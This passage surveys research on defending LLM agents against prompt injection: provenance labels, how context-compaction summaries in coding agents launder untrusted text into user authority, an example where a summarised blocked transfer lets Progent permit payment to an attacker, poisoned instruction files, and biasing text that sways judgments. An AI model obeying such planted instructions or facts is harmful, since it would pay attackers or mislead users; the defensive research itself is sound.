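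Another remedy is to estimate which inputs affected an action and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) does this for tool calls. On AgentDojo, with a small model as the agent, it removed 50% of label creep, compared with 38.3% for the next best method and at most 15.7% for six others. Nearly all the calls that carried out an attack kept their untrusted label, but there were misses in 3.9% of episodes. No attack got past the integrity policy in the test, but dropping labels based on an estimate gives up the certainty that made them attractive. It also gives attackers a new way in, since they can try to influence the agent without the estimate detecting it.

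### Labels lost in summaries and memory

A label protects data only as far as the program tracks it, and Garby and colleagues found a gap in how CaMeL tracks secrecy labels. Suppose a program sets a public variable, "rich", to true, and changes it to false only if Alice's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays true and keeps its public label, although its value now reveals that the balance isn't low. The program may then email it to anyone. Garby and colleagues built their own agent on a small programming language, with a computer-checked proof that labels in the language follow every flow of data. A program may still reveal a little by failing to finish, which the proof doesn't rule out.

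Summaries open a much wider gap between the authority a text should have and the authority it appears to have. When a conversation grows too long for a model, the software asks a model to summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The software inserted every summary as if it were a message from the user. OpenAI's own rules give no authority to the assistant's earlier messages, but a summary inserted this way appears to have the user's authority.

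The researchers studied the effect on Progent, a defence that reads the user's request and lists the actions the agent may take. In their example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. One transaction contains an order to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the transfer because a question about spending doesn't call for one. The software then summarises the conversation, and the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent treats that entry as the user's request and permits one transfer, to the attacker.

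Progent's standard version would avoid this trap because it makes its list only once per session. But an agent limited to that first list completed only 12% of later tasks. Fei and colleagues made the defence usable in long sessions by having Progent make a new list for each request, which raised completion to 68% but introduced the weakness.

Better summaries solve only part of the problem. The most capable models usually flagged planted instructions but rarely flagged planted facts. In one test, the user had stated which account should receive the rent, and a notice from an attacker gave a different one. Progent's list never allowed payment to the attacker's account when it was based on the user's own words, but when it was based on the summary, it did so in 91% of cases with one model writing the list and 59% with another. Telling the summariser to leave out account numbers didn't fix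 this. The resulting list often set no limit on who could be paid, and it still allowed the attacker's transfer in 41% of banking episodes.

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any check that sees only text and not who wrote it. If it accepts genuine records with probability p and forged ones with probability f, then

p − f ≤ D

Here D measures how different genuine and forged records look, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. With a D of 0.3, a check that accepts 95% of genuine notices must accept at least 65% of forged ones. If the attacker copies the format perfectly, the check must accept forged notices at the same rate as genuine ones. Symmetric reputation rules fail for the same reason when an attacker copies the whole network.

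The researchers keep the provenance that the summary loses. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival and carries the message forward word for word. The agent reads the summary, while Progent reads only the tagged messages. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded in 40 episodes, and eight further attacks designed to defeat it also failed. An attacker can still damage the record so that Progent permits nothing, which is inconvenient but much safer than a false permission. The tags can't help if the user says "pay whatever account is on the invoice", so the system then has to authenticate the invoice's source.

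Stored memory needs the same care, because it can carry untrusted text into a session whose user never saw the original. Some coding agents can edit a project's instruction file, which the software loads as a user message in the next session. If an attacker gets a sentence into that file, the model receives it as if the user had written it. Under Santos-Grueiro's rule, summaries and memories influenced by untrusted text stay marked as untrusted until a specific check releases a specific value. The four-origin scheme of Zhang, Huang and Gu seems vulnerable here, since the assistant's summary of a web page would count as the assistant's own output unless the application labelled it otherwise.

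### Bias without an instruction

Even perfect labels would leave one kind of influence untouched. Suppose an agent has to review a scientific paper, and the paper states that leading experts consider it the best work in its field. The sentence orders nothing, but the agent may give a better review because of it. Qu and colleagues call resistance to such influence judgment integrity, and define it as

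J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the material the agent has to read, J is the agent's decision, and δ is added text that doesn't change the right answer. The decision should be the same with or without δ.

Labelling a paper as untrusted can't stop it from biasing an agent's review, because the agent has to read the paper to review it. A quarantined model doesn't help much either. If it can return only a score from 1 to 10, it can't pass on instructions from the paper, but the paper can still bias it into returning a 9 instead of a 6. Similarly, a shopping agent that believes a planted review can buy the wrong product even though its user authorised the purchase and it used only permitted tools.

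Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL as fully protecting the choice of actions and the flow of data, but not protecting the model's judgement at all. The full marks seem generous, since they are reserved for provable protection and Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no such proof. The rating for judgement is hard to dispute. Filters that remove suspicious text help against some attempts to sway a model, but none can guarantee that its decision will be unchanged.

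Current models fall far short of the definition. In the experiments on conflicting sources, impossible statistics and the order of the reports both swayed some models, even though the reports contained no planted instructions.

The definition also requires someone to know which additions are irrelevant. Praise attributed to leading experts is good evidence about a paper if the experts wrote it, but almost worthless if the paper's author did. An agent has to find out who wrote the praise and weigh it by how much that writer deserves to be trusted, because deleting all praise would also remove the good evidence. This is the old problem of trust in a source, except that an adversary now writes part of the evidence.
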